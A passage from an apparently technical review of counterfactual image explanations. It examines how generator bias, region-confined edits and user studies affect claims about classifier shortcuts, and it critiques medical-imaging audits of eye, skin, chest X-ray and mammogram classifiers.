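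The generator in this experiment, Glow, was also biased because it was trained on the same doctored faces. Glow is an invertible network that gives every image its own latent code. In the published example, the edit changed the tag but not the hair color before repair, and the hair but not the tag afterward. Based on the linear example, we would expect both edits to change a mixture of the two. One likely reason they didn't is that the tag's opacity varied among people with the same hair color, so the training images showed one change without the other. However, these pictures were selected, and Bender and colleagues concede that it is less obvious what changed for the brightness shift.

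They also describe a real shortcut, learned by a classifier that distinguishes two stages of ovarian follicles in rats. Biologists identify these stages by the layers of cells around the egg. Heatmaps of the important pixels didn't reveal the classifier's strategy, but counterfactual edits changed the size of the follicle. After three rounds of repair with 100 edits each, the edits removed cells instead. The first set of edits alone would be weak evidence that the classifier had been using size, because a generator might well link size with growth on its own. The change after retraining makes it more likely. There was no balanced test set to confirm that the repaired classifier was more accurate.

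No study in this table compared both kinds of classifier with both kinds of generator.

| Method | Classifiers explained or tested | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN of Kumar and colleagues | Biased and debiased | Apparently trained on the same biased X-rays, once per classifier |
| DeCoDEx | Biased | Training data not given in the main text |
| FastDiME | Three levels of bias | Same edited images for all three classifiers |
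| SCE | Biased | Bias of the training data not given in the main text |
| CFKD | Biased, then repaired | Trained on the same biased faces |

### DiDAE and the railway tracks

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, from October 2026, combines a search for shortcuts with repair. Its method, DiDAE (disentangled diffusion autoencoder), is the one mentioned earlier that ranks concepts from a dictionary. A frozen foundation model, which is a large pretrained vision network such as CLIP, turns an image into a vector $z$. The dictionary contains directions $v_k$ in that vector space, each of which ideally stands for one concept. An edit along one direction is

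$$z' = z + (c_k' - c_k)\, v_k$$

where $c_k$ is the concept's current strength and $c_k'$ is the lowest or highest strength found in a set of real images. A diffusion decoder then draws $z'$, reusing noise recovered from the original image so that the pose and layout mostly stay the same.

To find the directions that a classifier uses, DiDAE first fits a linear model that imitates the classifier, which narrows thousands of directions down to a few. It then generates the edited images that the linear model predicts will flip the label. DiDAE counts an edit as a verified flip only if the real classifier's label flips and encoding the edited image again shows that the intended concept moved in the right direction.

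Verification changed the ranking considerably. In one test, the experimenters planted a shortcut by training a classifier on fireboats with water jets and lifeboats without them. The imitation predicted 309 flips for a direction automatically named "hertfordshire", but only 4 passed verification. The water jet direction ranked first, with 92 of 444 predicted flips passing. This is a fair test of the ranking, but the dictionary was certain to contain the shortcut because the experimenters had used the same dictionary direction to select the training images.

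The classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars was trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no planted shortcut. The direction that changed the railway tracks ranked second, behind one that changed the body of the car. The "tracks" edits often show no car, and the classifier labels these images of empty track as freight cars. According to the paper, these edits often recompose the whole scene, so some predictions may have flipped because the passenger car disappeared.

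The first author acted as the teacher and marked the direction as a shortcut. To measure the effect of repair, the paper divides the test images into groups by class and shortcut, here freight or passenger cars with or without tracks, and averages the accuracies of the groups so that rare ones count equally. Gain is the share of the remaining error that repair removes:

$$\text{Gain} = \frac{\text{AGA}_{\text{after}} - \text{AGA}_{\text{before}}}{1 - \text{AGA}_{\text{before}}}$$

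where AGA is this average group accuracy. For the train cars it rose from 96.4 to 97.2 percent, a Gain of 21.6 percent.

That improvement depends on very few images. The original classifier misclassified one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Correcting the freight-car error alone would raise the four-group average by 0.9 percentage points, slightly more than the whole improvement. The evidence for a track shortcut therefore comes mainly from the verified flips.

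The planted water jet gives stronger evidence that repair works. Average group accuracy rose from 95.5 to 98.1 percent, a Gain of 58.4 percent. Accuracy improved more on images without a jet, from 93.4 to 98.1 percent, than on images with one, from 98.8 to 99.3 percent. This makes sense because repair should help most with fireboats that have no jet.

### What Gain catches that other scores miss

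The non-adversarial rate is reliable only if a meaningless pattern fools just the network it was made for. The DiDAE paper notes that some patterns fool every classifier trained on the same data. Such a pattern would flip the predictions of both the classifier and its copy, and if it also fooled the oracle, it could score well on diversity, on sparsity and on whether the right feature changed. The paper therefore gives more weight to Gain, which it calculates from accuracy on real images. It argues that a meaningless edit "teaches the student nothing", where the student is the classifier being repaired.

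The results on faces partly support this. For a classifier that had learned to use gender as a shortcut for blond hair, 96.5 percent of SCE's flips carried over to a second network, compared with 82.7 percent of DiDAE's. But DiDAE had the higher Gain, averaging 35.5 percent over four runs against 23.4 percent in SCE's single run. In a random sample of the edits, SCE often painted masks and textures on faces, while DiDAE's changes to hair color or apparent gender looked photographic.

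The claim that a meaningless edit teaches a classifier nothing is probably too strong. Adversarial training uses such edits, in the form of adversarial images with their original labels, and it does change a classifier. It may not improve accuracy on the groups where the shortcut fails, but this needs testing. The paper could have reported the Gain from retraining a classifier on deliberately meaningless edits.

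### Repair without a faithful explanation

A high Gain shows that the edited images and the teacher's labels together helped break the link between the shortcut and the class, but not that each edit revealed what the classifier had used. In DiDAE, once someone has chosen a direction, the classifier determines only whether to increase or decrease the concept. Two classifiers that lead to the same choice therefore get the same edited image, even if one relies on the concept heavily and the other hardly at all.

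The DeCoDEx experiments show how far usefulness and faithfulness can diverge. Fathi and colleagues added 200 edits to the training data with the planted dots and retrained the classifier. The table gives the retrained classifier's accuracy on real test images, and the last column gives the result of applying the Gain formula to the four groups.

| Added edits | Effusion, dot | Effusion, no dot | Healthy, dot | Healthy, no dot | Gain |
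|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.2% | 8% | 100% | – |
| Made without the detector | 98.5% | 0% | 16.6% | 100% | 4% |
| Made with the detector | 90.6% | 12.1% | 53.1% | 98.0% | 24% |

The edits made without the detector mostly changed the dot, which this classifier relied on, and they hardly helped. The edits that left the dot alone helped much more, although they were misleading explanations. The labels probably explain the difference. If an edit that only adds a dot to healthy lungs enters the training data as "effusion", it reinforces the shortcut. A CFKD teacher would have kept the label "healthy", and the same picture could then have helped remove the shortcut.

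A teacher can also accept a faulty edit. With a biased generator, the edit for a classifier that uses only the mark is $(0.8, 1)$, so the signs of disease change too. A teacher who looks for the disease will accept this edit and not discover that the classifier uses the mark. The 2023 rule then adds the image to the training data with both the disease and the mark changed, which preserves their correlation. DiDAE discards accepted edits, which avoids that harm but leaves the shortcut in place. Low Gain can therefore indicate entanglement, but a poor teacher or a classifier that is hard to retrain would also produce it.

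Gain also depends heavily on the rest of the procedure. In the DiDAE paper, the same kind of edits gave a Gain of 32.7 percent when used to repair a separate network on the blond-hair task, and 70.6 percent when used to repair a linear classifier on the foundation model's own features. The 32.7 percent fell to 20.9 percent when a person judged whole directions at once instead of an oracle judging each image.

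Results for DiME on Square varied even more. The SCE paper reported a Gain of 9.3 percent. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), an early version of the DiDAE work, reported 0, and the October 2026 paper reported 69.1. In the October experiment, DiME produced a flip that a second network confirmed for only 8 percent of the original images. A method can evidently achieve a large Gain even if most of its explanations fail. The October paper notes that a few reasonable images may be enough to repair a classifier on simple data.

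A control experiment could measure how much of the Gain depends on explaining the classifier being repaired. It would repair two copies of the biased classifier with the same generator, teacher and number of images, one using edits made for that classifier and the other using edits made for an unbiased one. If the two Gains were similar, the improvement would come from varied images with correct labels, and would be little evidence that the edits explained the biased classifier. None of these papers reports that comparison.

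## How people read counterfactual images

To read a counterfactual image, a person has to see what changed and then work out what the classifier uses. Someone who sees the change correctly can still be wrong about the classifier. A teacher who misreads an edit during classifier repair can leave the shortcut in place, and an auditor who misreads one can report the wrong shortcut.

### Naming the change

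In the first part of the user study in *Explaining in Style*, participants watched four short animations, each changing one attribute of an image. The two on the left changed the same attribute, such as glasses. One of the two on the right also changed that attribute, and participants had to pick it, so guessing would be right half the time. The study compared the six leading StylEx attributes with six chosen from a standard GAN using the earlier method of Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman.

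| Classifier | Correct matches, StylEx | Correct matches, earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 96% | 78% |
| Perceived age | 98% | 85% |
| Plants | 92% | 91% |
| Cats/dogs | 93% | 65% |

In the second part, other people described the changes in a few words. For every StylEx attribute but one, all the descriptions shared a word. This was true of fewer than half of the earlier method's attributes.

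Participants could do both tasks without knowing anything about the classifier, so the results measure the legibility of the explanations, not their faithfulness to the classifier. On plants, people matched the two methods' attributes equally well, even though StylEx's attributes flipped about six times as many labels. Entanglement doesn't necessarily lower the score either, because if a generator always grays the hair when it adds wrinkles, people will recognize the same combination every time.

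### Learning what the classifier uses

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, object that naming the changed property does not show what users have learned about the model. They instead asked people which features a classifier uses, and built a synthetic dataset, Two4Two, to check the answers.

Two4Two shows two kinds of abstract animal made of eight blocks. "Peeky" has one pair of legs moved in toward the middle of its body, and "Stretchy" has them moved outward. In ambiguous cases, body color helps predict the class. Stretchy usually has rounder blocks, but block shape gives no extra help in those cases. Background color and posture are unrelated to the class. Because the experimenters could redraw any image with one feature changed, they could measure how often each change flipped the classifier's label.

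The main study had 240 participants, of whom 192 gave valid answers. One group (71 people) saw a grid of 50 ordinary images sorted by the classifier's score. Another (62 people) saw rows of counterfactual images, where each row gradually changed one animal from one class toward the other. Everyone then rated five features as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier.

| Feature | Labels flipped by changing it | Expected answer | Correct, image grid | Correct, counterfactuals |
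|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | Relevant | 85.9% | 100% |
| Body color | 7.1% | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background | 2.6% | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Posture | about 3.5% | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| All five | – | – | 80.8% | 84.5% |

The overall difference was not statistically significant, but counterfactuals did help people find the color bias, which many in the grid group missed. Some participants reasoned that color couldn't matter because both classes included blue animals, and most people who expected a rule that separated the classes perfectly failed to find the bias. In an earlier pilot, *Two4Two* (2021), 30 people used a similar display of examples. Of these, 83 percent found the main feature, but fewer than half found either of the two planted biases. A third group in the 2022 study saw automatically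 discovered concepts instead and got only 32 percent right, which is worse than guessing.

The errors about the background are more relevant to generator bias. The edits changed the background by only 0.045 on average, as measured by a separate network, compared with 0.662 for leg position and 0.440 for body color. In the counterfactual group, 21 people mentioned a background change, and 12 of them concluded that the classifier used it. The others thought the change was too small to matter. The classifier produced these edits without a separate generator, since it was an invertible network that can turn its internal features back into an image. In the wrinkles-only example, gray hair changes 0.8 times as much as wrinkles, so viewers would have much less reason to dismiss that change as too subtle.

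The expected answer, that the background is irrelevant, is debatable. Changing the background flipped the label almost as often as changing the block shape did, so a participant who called the background relevant was not entirely wrong. The main reason to call only shape relevant is that it pushed the score fairly consistently in one direction, while the background's effect was random.

Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OCTET*, found a clearer benefit. They planted a flaw in a classifier that decides whether a car can turn right, so that vehicles on the left could also affect its decision. They edited photographs with a GAN that represents a street scene as movable blobs. Twenty people saw photographs, the classifier's decisions and the edits, while a control group of 20 saw only the photographs and decisions. Both groups then predicted the classifier's decisions on new photographs.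 Those who had seen the edits were right 70 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent for the control group. When asked what they had understood about the classifier, 65 percent of those who had seen the edits mentioned the left side, and nobody in the control group did.

The better predictions are good evidence that people learned something true, because the experimenters compared those predictions with the classifier's actual decisions. The 65 percent is harder to interpret, because it includes every answer containing the word "left" and the study had no classifier without the flaw. If the GAN tended to move cars on both sides of the road for any classifier, people would have mentioned the left side even when the classifier didn't have the flaw. The control group also had less help than the grid group in the Two4Two study, because its photographs weren't sorted by the classifier's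 score.

About a third of the people who saw the counterfactual edits still missed the flaw. Zemni and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust benchmarks that use an oracle classifier to check the edits for a planted bias, because people may not notice a bias even when the edits contain it.

Counterfactuals can also fail to improve understanding when no generator is involved. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) presented them as lists of feature values, which rules out image-generation errors. Ordinary counterfactuals, which gave single values, did not significantly improve people's understanding of the model over no explanation, and only those that gave intervals did.

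### Studies of diffusion edits

User studies of diffusion edits often collect participants' opinions of the images. One of the two studies in *Explaining in Diffusion* (2025) assessed edit quality and disentanglement, and participants in *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* preferred its edits, finding them more meaningful and subtle. People can judge by eye whether an edit changes one thing or several, but not which changes affected the classifier.

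In *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025) tested what people learned about the classes rather than about a classifier. Their method uses CLIP to represent each training image as a vector and calculates the difference between the average vectors of the two classes. It adds this difference to the vector of the image to be edited, and a diffusion model redraws the image to match. People who trained with these edits became significantly better at telling the classes apart than people who trained with unpaired images. For two types of simulated black hole, the edits drew attention to differences that experts had not identified.

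Entanglement does little harm in this kind of teaching, because gray hair is a useful clue to age whether or not a particular classifier uses it. But these edits, like He and Gori's, would look the same for every classifier.

In *V-CECE*, Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) compared people's expectations with classifiers' behavior. They used Stable Diffusion to edit driving scenes one object at a time until the classifier's label changed, for example from "stop" to "move". Volunteers marked the step in each sequence at which they thought the label should change. For DenseNet, an image classifier, they thought it should change after an average of 2.2 edits, but it changed after an average of 5.2. The gap was smaller for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a vision-language model from 2024, where the volunteers' average was 1.3 edits and the model's was 2.2.

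In one example, the first edit removed a car that was blocking the road. People agreed that the label should be "move", but DenseNet's label didn't change until the sixth edit. By then the edits had also removed a pavement and a building and added a halo. Someone who compared only the first and last pictures would probably attribute the new label to the missing car, although removing the car had not been enough to change it. Removing the car might still have been necessary, and DenseNet might have been responding to the accumulated damage to the image. For EfficientNet, another ordinary classifier, volunteers judged only 30 percent of the images to be visually correct.

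Spanos and colleagues describe a similar risk in methods that leave the content of the edit to a diffusion model. If Stable Diffusion adds a blob that looks like a bus, viewers may conclude that the classifier responds to buses, when it may only be responding to the altered pixels. Their survey was small, and they treat its results as early evidence.

No user study seems to have deliberately shown people misleading edits and measured how many they believed. Researchers could pair a classifier known to use only wrinkles with a generator that also grays the hair when it adds wrinkles, then ask participants whether hair color matters to the classifier. A second group could see edits from a generator that adds wrinkles without graying the hair.

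### Confirmation bias and edits confined to a region

In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025) warn that changing many things in an image at once invites confirmation bias. In their example, an existing method edited a photograph of a jay until the classifier labeled it a bulbul, another kind of bird. The edit changed the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. Viewers can't tell from the picture which change mattered, so they can pick the one that fits what they already believe, such as the caption if they suspect that the classifier relies on shortcuts.

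Their remedy is to allow changes only inside a chosen region. If $R$ is a mask that equals 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, the edited image $x'$ has to satisfy

$$f(x') = y' \quad \text{and} \quad (1-R)\odot x' = (1-R)\odot x$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The second condition keeps everything outside the region exactly as it was. If the label flips, changes inside the region were sufficient, given the rest of the picture. For the jay, editing only the head was enough to flip the label, and so was editing only the body.

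RCSB uses a generator trained to fill in missing parts of images, and steers it with the classifier's gradient. A user can draw the region to edit or name an object for a segmentation model to find. RCSB can also take the region from a saliency map by adding up the pixel scores within small squares and keeping the highest-scoring squares. Luu and colleagues similarly use a visual explanation of the classifier to decide where to edit.

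With regions covering 10 percent of the image, RCSB flipped 94.7 percent of the labels between zebra and sorrel (a type of horse). Its FID was 8.0, compared with 33.1 for DVCE, and its COUT was 0.74, while all the earlier methods had negative values. However, confining edits to a small region in itself improves both scores. Sobieski and colleagues acknowledge this for FID, and COUT improves because an edit confined to a tenth of the image is complete after an early step.

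They also asked 15 people with machine learning backgrounds to compare confined and ordinary edits. About 87 percent found the confined edits more useful for understanding the classifier. In a second study, 11 people saw confined edits that corrected the classifier's mistakes, and in 80 percent of cases they said they could identify what the classifier had been missing. Their descriptions almost always matched what the edits had added, which is again evidence that the edits were legible. They did not check participants' conclusions against a known answer in either study. One reason participants gave for preferring confined edits was that the edits agreed better with human intuition, but people affected by confirmation bias would prefer them for the same reason.

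Flipping the label by changing only one region is weak evidence that the region is special. The table gives the share of labels that RCSB flipped when its changes were confined to different kinds of region.

| Region open to change | Zebra/sorrel | Cheetah/cougar | Egyptian/Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important 10% of the image | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |
| The animal, found by segmentation | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
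| Random shape covering 10–20% | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| 10% of the image, chosen after ignoring the most important half of the pixels | 78.5% | 93.1% | 94.6% |

Sobieski and colleagues present the last two rows as proof that the method is versatile. But if editing a random region flips the label about nine times in ten, a user who suspects the head, the feathers or the branch will usually get a flip that seems to confirm the suspicion, so the choice of region can introduce confirmation bias. Some random regions overlap with important features, and the method tends to edit the overlap. This could explain some of the flips, but it explains the last row less well, unless the saliency map was wrong about which pixels matter. Some flips could also be adversarial, and none of the five scores in the paper's main comparison measures whether a flip carries over to another classifier.

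A user could guard against this by testing several regions of the same size, including some that should be irrelevant, and comparing how much each changes the classifier's score. Filling the same region without guidance would also be a useful control.

Even a reliable flip doesn't show that the classifier normally depends on the edited region. RCSB could change the classifier's prediction from cat to tiger by editing either the paws or the snout. Sobieski and colleagues also warn that a new feature, such as a red eye on the bird, may matter only in combination with something already in the picture. Their introduction is less cautious, saying that a confined edit lets viewers state with certainty what the new prediction is based on.

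Confining the edit to one region removes entanglement between features in different places. For the wrinkles-only classifier, allowing only the facial skin to change would turn the edit $(1, 0.8)$ into $(1, 0)$, and allowing only the hair to change would leave the label unchanged. Confinement can't separate features within the same region. The generator may change the bird's beak, eye color and crest together because they occur together in its training data, even though one of them would have been enough to change the label.

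Counterfactual images can also fail to reveal a classifier's reliance on features that the generator never draws. For example, if the generator never draws date stamps and an auditor lets it edit only the corner of an unstamped photograph, the corner will look irrelevant even if the classifier relies on stamps.

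## Case reports from medical imaging

Medical researchers have used generator-made edits to examine classifiers whose shortcuts nobody knew in advance. These studies have no planted shortcut to compare the edits with, so the value of a finding depends on what else the generator could have changed and how the researchers checked the finding.

### StylEx and a panel of experts

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. Three tasks use photographs of the front of the eye, three use retinal photographs and two use chest X-rays. They trained the StylEx generators on the same images as the classifiers.

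Each generator had 5,952 style coordinates. Lang and colleagues discarded the first 2,048, which tended to make coarse and often unrealistic changes. They moved each remaining coordinate up and down and kept it if it shifted the classifier's output by more than 0.15 in enough of the images, usually about 10 percent. The output also had to shift the opposite way when the coordinate was moved the opposite way. This left 42 attributes across the eight tasks. Because time was short, one expert in each field chose 15 of them for discussion by a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists.

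The panel described each change, searched the medical literature and proposed reasons the change might affect the prediction. A blog post with the same title (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) lists the four categories used to sort the attributes: known associations, known associations that need more statistical work, new associations, and associations that probably reflect confounding or other bias. The table summarizes the panel's comments.

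| Prediction | Change that raised it | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens; dimmer red reflex | Known signs |
| Low hemoglobin | Fainter vessels on the white of the eye | Known sign |
| Low hemoglobin | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Confounding by sex and age |
| High blood sugar | Paler eyelid margin | Possible new sign |
| High blood sugar | Thinner pale ring around the cornea | Bias in which patients the data include |
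| Smoker | Wider retinal veins | Known association |
| High blood pressure | Narrower retinal arteries | Known sign |
| Male | More visible vessels beneath the retina | Opposite of earlier research; needs study |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Larger left ventricle; wider upper mediastinum | Known signs |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Different exposure | Probably the use of portable machines for sicker patients |
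| Black patient | More conspicuous bones | Reported association, cause unclear |
| Black patient | Lower collarbones; smaller upper lungs | Probably confounding |

These categories depend on whether medicine can explain an attribute, not on whether the classifier uses it. A biased generator would also draw known signs of disease. Suppose the blood-pressure classifier responds to another sign of hypertension that usually accompanies narrow arteries. A generator trained on the same retinal images could narrow the arteries whenever it drew that sign, and an ophthalmologist would recognize the narrowing. Lang and colleagues call rediscoveries of known signs positive controls. They are good evidence that the generator can draw signs of disease, but weaker evidence about which signs the classifier uses.

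The eyeliner finding has the same weakness. Lang and colleagues had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and the eyeliner coordinate raised its prediction of "female". Women wear eyeliner more often than men and tend to have lower hemoglobin, so the panel suspected that the classifier had learned a confounder. That is plausible, but the coordinate might also change the lashes or skin slightly, and the classifier could be using those changes to predict sex. Lang and colleagues suggest that patients could remove makeup for future data collection, which would help only if the classifier responds to the makeup itself.

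The researchers checked two of the explanations against their data. The ring around the cornea and blood sugar both usually increase with age, so it was odd that a thicker ring lowered the classifier's prediction of high blood sugar. The panel suspected that the screening program had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained were healthier. Plots of the data by age supported this.

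The collarbones sit higher in X-rays taken from the front, the usual view for patients in bed. In the dataset, 68.9 percent of Black patients' X-rays used this view, compared with 75.9 percent of White patients'. The direction fits the finding, but the difference is small. From the published counts, a classifier using only the view would have an AUC of about 0.53 for identifying Black patients, barely better than chance. The real classifier's AUC was 0.96, so the view can explain very little of its accuracy.

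Both checks also confirm only that a correlation exists in the data. The generator was trained on the same data, so it could have learned the correlation whether or not the classifier did.

Exposure would be the easiest attribute to test, because anyone can lighten or darken a real X-ray without a generator. Lang and colleagues report no such test, and their abstract links abnormality to underexposure while their results link it to overexposure. The panel noted that portable X-rays can be overexposed or underexposed, so the filter could also have hidden part of the effect, as in the earlier leaf example.

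The choice of attributes for discussion probably favored medical signs over shortcuts, because the experts preferred changes that were easy to see and physiologically plausible. An auditor looking for shortcuts would want to see the implausible ones too. The possible new sign of high blood sugar also deserves extra caution, because that classifier's AUC was only 0.70, and Lang and colleagues had aimed to include classifiers above about 0.8.

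### Five skin-lesion classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes. Two came from phone apps, two from academic research, and one imitated the winner of a 2020 competition. The study later appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*.

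DeGrave and colleagues used Progressive Exaggeration but changed it to reduce generator bias. In the original method, the discriminator compares an edited image with real images that get the same classifier score. This encourages the generator to add anything typical of those images, including features the classifier ignores. Their discriminator instead compares the edit with real images of every score. They also made two edits of each photograph, one the classifier labeled benign and one it labeled malignant, and compared these with each other. Any change the generator makes to every image then appears in both edits and cancels out.

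They argue that each remaining difference must matter to the classifier. That claim is too strong, because their discriminator still penalizes unusual combinations of features. In the earlier example, deep wrinkles without gray hair would be unusual in the generator's training data, so this penalty could still lead the generator to change both.

DeGrave and colleagues trained ten generators, one for each combination of five classifiers and two image collections. ISIC has 20,260 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Their selection from Fitzpatrick17k has 889 ordinary photographs. After removing edits with visible artifacts, they kept 100 ISIC images and 92 photographs, which gave 960 pairs of edits across the five classifiers. Two dermatologists examined the pairs without knowing which image the classifier had labeled malignant. They first described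 the differences in their own words, and later also chose from a list based on their earlier answers.

The most common difference for every classifier was a darker lesion. The dermatologists also named features they use themselves, such as the number of colors, irregular pigment networks and a blue-white veil. The surrounding skin also differed in its hair, grooves, brown spots, redness, pink tint and darkness. DeGrave and colleagues found no dermatological literature establishing these background features as common signs of melanoma.

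They then checked the pink tint on real images by shifting the colors of all 20,260 ISIC images with a formula and rerunning the classifiers. DeepDerm, one of the academic classifiers, scored pinker images as more benign, and the phone app Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as the edits had suggested. The largest change in a classifier's output was 0.17. This is strong evidence because no generator made the test images and all five classifiers received the same ones.

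The check covers only one attribute, and DeGrave and colleagues say that existing techniques cannot reliably alter most of the others in isolation. The most worrying untested finding is that darker surrounding skin pushed classifiers toward "malignant" in ordinary photographs. This could reflect skin tone, lighting or camera settings, which they acknowledge their generators may entangle. The color shift kept lightness fixed, so it did not test this finding. The same formula could darken real photographs, although uniform darkening would look more like poor lighting than dark skin.

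The generator may also partly explain a second finding. ModelDerm, the other academic classifier, usually associated darker lesions with "benign" on dermatoscope images. It had never been trained on such images and was the least accurate of the five classifiers on them. As in the earlier example with random classifiers, a generator that strongly varies pigmentation could produce large pigmentation changes in either direction, even for a classifier that hardly responds to pigmentation.

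DeGrave and colleagues also retrained generators from scratch and found that the same attributes changed. This makes it unlikely that the findings are accidents of a single training run, a possibility that remains open for StylEx. But every generator could still have learned the same correlation, since all were trained on the same photographs.

### Chest drains and masks

Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so the two usually appear together in chest X-rays. In one dataset, only 1 percent of the images show a drain without a collapsed lung. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) found that a diffusion editor guided only by text often removed the drain when asked to remove the collapsed lung. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) explains more generally that a prompt does not specify which features cause which, so the model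 relies on correlations in its training data.

A counterfactual edit that removes both a collapsed lung and the chest drain can hide a shortcut. If the classifier detects drains instead of collapsed lungs, the edit will still change its label to "healthy", and the classifier will seem to have recognized the collapsed lung.

RadEdit prevents this with two masks. The edit mask $m_{\text{edit}}$ marks where the prompt applies, and the keep mask $m_{\text{keep}}$ marks what must stay the same. At each denoising step, the model predicts the noise with the prompt ($\epsilon_c$) and without it ($\epsilon_u$), and RadEdit combines the predictions with guidance strength $w$:

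$$\epsilon = \epsilon_u + m_{\text{edit}} \odot w\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u)$$

It then removes some of the noise. Let $y$ be the result and $\hat{x}$ a copy of the original image at the same noise level. To restore the protected region, RadEdit replaces $y$ with

$$y + m_{\text{keep}} \odot (\hat{x} - y)$$

Areas outside both masks can still adjust, which avoids visible seams.

With RadEdit, Pérez-García and colleagues chose the edit in advance instead of searching for one that flips a label, and measured whether classifiers gave the right answer afterward. In one test they removed the collapsed lung but kept the drain, and in another they removed signs of COVID-19 but kept marks that identify the source of the X-ray. In each test, they evaluated a classifier trained on biased data and a more robust one.

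| Edit | Classifier | Accuracy, real test images | Accuracy, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung removed, drain kept | Biased | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung removed, drain kept | More robust | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| COVID-19 removed, source marks kept | Biased | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 removed, source marks kept | More robust | 74.4% | 76.0% |

The robust classifiers are a useful control because they would also have failed if the edits had damaged the images in a way that misleads any classifier. The control is not perfect, since a biased classifier could be sensitive to some remnant of the disease that the robust one ignores. The robust lung classifier also lost 12 percentage points. Pérez-García and colleagues attribute this to some remaining reliance on drains, but flawed edits could have the same effect. The main result is still convincing because earlier studies of real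 X-rays found the same two shortcuts.

Like RCSB's regions, the masks can't separate features in the same part of the image, and somebody has to draw them accurately. Pérez-García and colleagues tried an existing method that predicts the edit mask automatically. The predicted masks often included the drain and overlapped poorly with the experts' outlines (a Dice score of 18.4 out of 100).

They also suspect that the diffusion model makes X-rays from unfamiliar sources look more like its training images. Without masks, edits of such X-rays erased the left and right markers and altered the abdomen and arms. An auditor checking whether a classifier relies on a hospital's markings could lose the evidence this way.

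### An unrequested enlarged heart

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) added diseases to normal chest X-rays using a text-guided diffusion model without masks. A radiologist and a radiology resident assessed 800 edited images and judged 93 percent realistic. For six of the eight diseases, the requested finding was present in 89 to 99 percent of the images. However, an enlarged heart also appeared in 92 percent of the edits that requested fluid in the lungs, and in 35 to 50 percent of the edits for each of the other conditions.

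Cooke and colleagues then ran four existing X-ray models on the edited images. Adding one disease changed the models' predictions for the other diseases, so the researchers concluded that all four models probably use shortcuts. That conclusion doesn't follow for predictions of an enlarged heart. Suppose an accurate model raises its heart score by 45 percentile points whenever the heart really is enlarged, and the generator enlarges the heart in 35 to 50 percent of the images. The average score will then rise by about 16 to 23 points without any shortcut.

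The unrequested change to the heart can't directly explain why adding fluid to the lungs changed the predictions for hernia, since the readers rarely saw unrelated diseases in the edited images. Redrawing the image could still have affected those predictions, and a suitable control for this would be to redraw each X-ray with a prompt for a normal one. The comparison between models is more informative because all of them were given the same edited images. Predictions from one multi-task model and one foundation model changed much less than those from the others, so some of the effect must come from the models.

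Retraining a model on real and edited X-rays improved its AUC on real images by 3 to 19 percent in internal tests. In external tests, AUC improved for five of six diseases. As with the repair experiments, this shows that the edits were useful as training data, but not that the original diagnosis of shortcuts was correct. The retrained model also tended to underpredict a disease when another was present, probably because each edit had added only one disease.

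Cooke and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, including the possibility of changes too subtle for a person to see. They also note that their readers saw no real images for comparison.

### Realistic edits of eyes and breasts

In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with more than 35 years of experience rated 70 edited and 30 real mammograms without knowing which were which. Both kinds often got middling ratings for realism, and the edits scored slightly lower. The paper suggests that some of the apparent lack of realism was already in the source images. It did not test whether the classifier's predictions stayed consistent between matched images, so the radiologist's ratings support the plausibility of the edits but not their faithfulness.

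The diffusion method in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* had to generate diseased retinas, which a standard GAN had failed to do in the StylEx experiments. Only 480 of its 46,921 main training photographs showed severe or proliferative diabetic retinopathy. The researchers added about 1,500 severe cases from two other collections and sampled photographs of diseased eyes more often during training. Experts could not distinguish the edited photographs from real ones, but they identified edited OCT scans (cross-sections of the retina) more often than chance.

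A larger number of diseased images should reduce the coverage gap, but these tests also measure only plausibility. The method uses DVCE's cone projection, which produced recognizable features even for an untrained network, so a convincing lesion is weak evidence that the classifier being explained uses such lesions.

An edit can also look realistic but show a different person's eye. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (Posada, Karbole and colleagues, 2026) tested three text-guided editors on OCT scans from patients with macular degeneration. Four clinically trained readers judged whether pairs of scans showed the same eye. One editor, SDEdit, adds noise to a scan and denoises it under a new prompt. When its settings were chosen only for realism and successful editing, readers judged its edits to show a different eye more often than the same eye. For the other two editors, readers judged about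 as accurately as they did on pairs of real scans.

Posada and colleagues trained a network to recognize whether two scans show the same eye. When they chose settings partly by its results, the edits preserved the patient's identity better, with little loss of realism or editing success. They criticize the usual distance scores because a small change can alter identity and a large one can preserve it.

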